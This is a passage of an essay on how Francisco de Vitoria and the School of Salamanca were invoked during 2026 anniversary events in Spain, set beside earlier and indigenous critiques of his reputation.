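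In an address to the Spanish parliament on 8 June, Pope Leo XIV credited teachers at Salamanca with seeing that reason could not justify something merely because force or self-interest made it convenient (Holy See Press Office, *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Spain*, 2026). He said that Vitoria and others had helped people to recognise every human being as a subject of rights and duties, but that "society and the Church herself did not always live up to these insights". His description fits Vitoria's reply to the claim that the Indians were inferior, but it fits the rest of the lecture less well, because Vitoria also used natural reason to argue for several grounds for war.

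On 23 November, at a session on Vitoria chaired by King Felipe VI at the Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences in Madrid, the philosopher Adela Cortina argued that Vitoria's school had anticipated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Infobae's *El rey destaca la vigencia del pensamiento de Francisco de Vitoria* (2026) reports her saying that the school had defended the Indians' rights to life, property and freedom from forced conversion "because they are rational beings". Vitoria went further on property, since he counted infants as owners too. But he protected religious freedom less than the Universal Declaration does, since he allowed war against rulers who kept preachers out.

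At the same session, the sociologist Emilio Lamo de Espinosa distinguished condemning cruelty from asking by what right anyone conquers. According to Libertad Digital, he also said that the people asking this were professors attached to the monarchy's own institutions. Corchado, quoted by Salamanca24horas, said more proudly that few empires had ever stopped to ask whether they were just, and that Spain had. Charles V's halt to conquests in 1550 gives this some support, but the crown never made its rule depend on the answer.

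The jurist Pablo Lucas Murillo hoped that Vitoria's defence of the Indians would encourage Spain to respect immigrants' dignity. The right to travel that Vitoria argued for suits this purpose better than it suited the Indies, because migrants to Spain today, unlike the Spaniards in the Indies, have no army behind them.

Others used the anniversary to defend Spain's reputation. After the king admitted there had been "much abuse" in the conquest, Salamanca's mayor, Carlos García Carbayo, replied that nobody was in a position to reproach Spain. Salamanca24horas' *Carbayo, sobre la influencia de la Escuela de Salamanca en Iberoamérica* quotes him as saying that Spaniards had set the limits that protected people and deserved "universal praise". Some Spaniards argued for limits, and the crown put some of those limits into law. But for most Indians, protection depended on officials who also had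 to deliver tribute and silver.

According to Salamanca24horas' *Francisco de Vitoria 'revive' en Salamanca y es investido doctor 'honoris causa'*, María Martín Gómez, the philosopher who presented Vitoria for his honorary doctorate, declined to treat him as a "glory of our fatherland" and preferred to describe him as a man faithful to his ideals.

In 1926 scholars from several countries met at Salamanca for the fourth centenary, and the American lawyer James Brown Scott later wrote a book hailing Vitoria as the founder of international law and even as a liberal. Boast finds Scott's enthusiasm harmless but naive, and cites the historian Garrett Mattingly's view that most of the Spanish school's conclusions were already implicit in the work of twelfth-century canon lawyers. Davidson thinks a close reading does not justify Vitoria's reputation as an unqualified supporter of indigenous rights.

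Indigenous criticism of Vitoria also predates the anniversary. In *Superiority and federal-Indian relations*, Newcomb (2011), a Shawnee and Lenape writer, draws on Anghie's argument that Vitoria treated an idealised version of Spanish practices as universal law. Newcomb connects this with current US law on tribes, under which the conquering nation's courts decide what rights the first owners keep.
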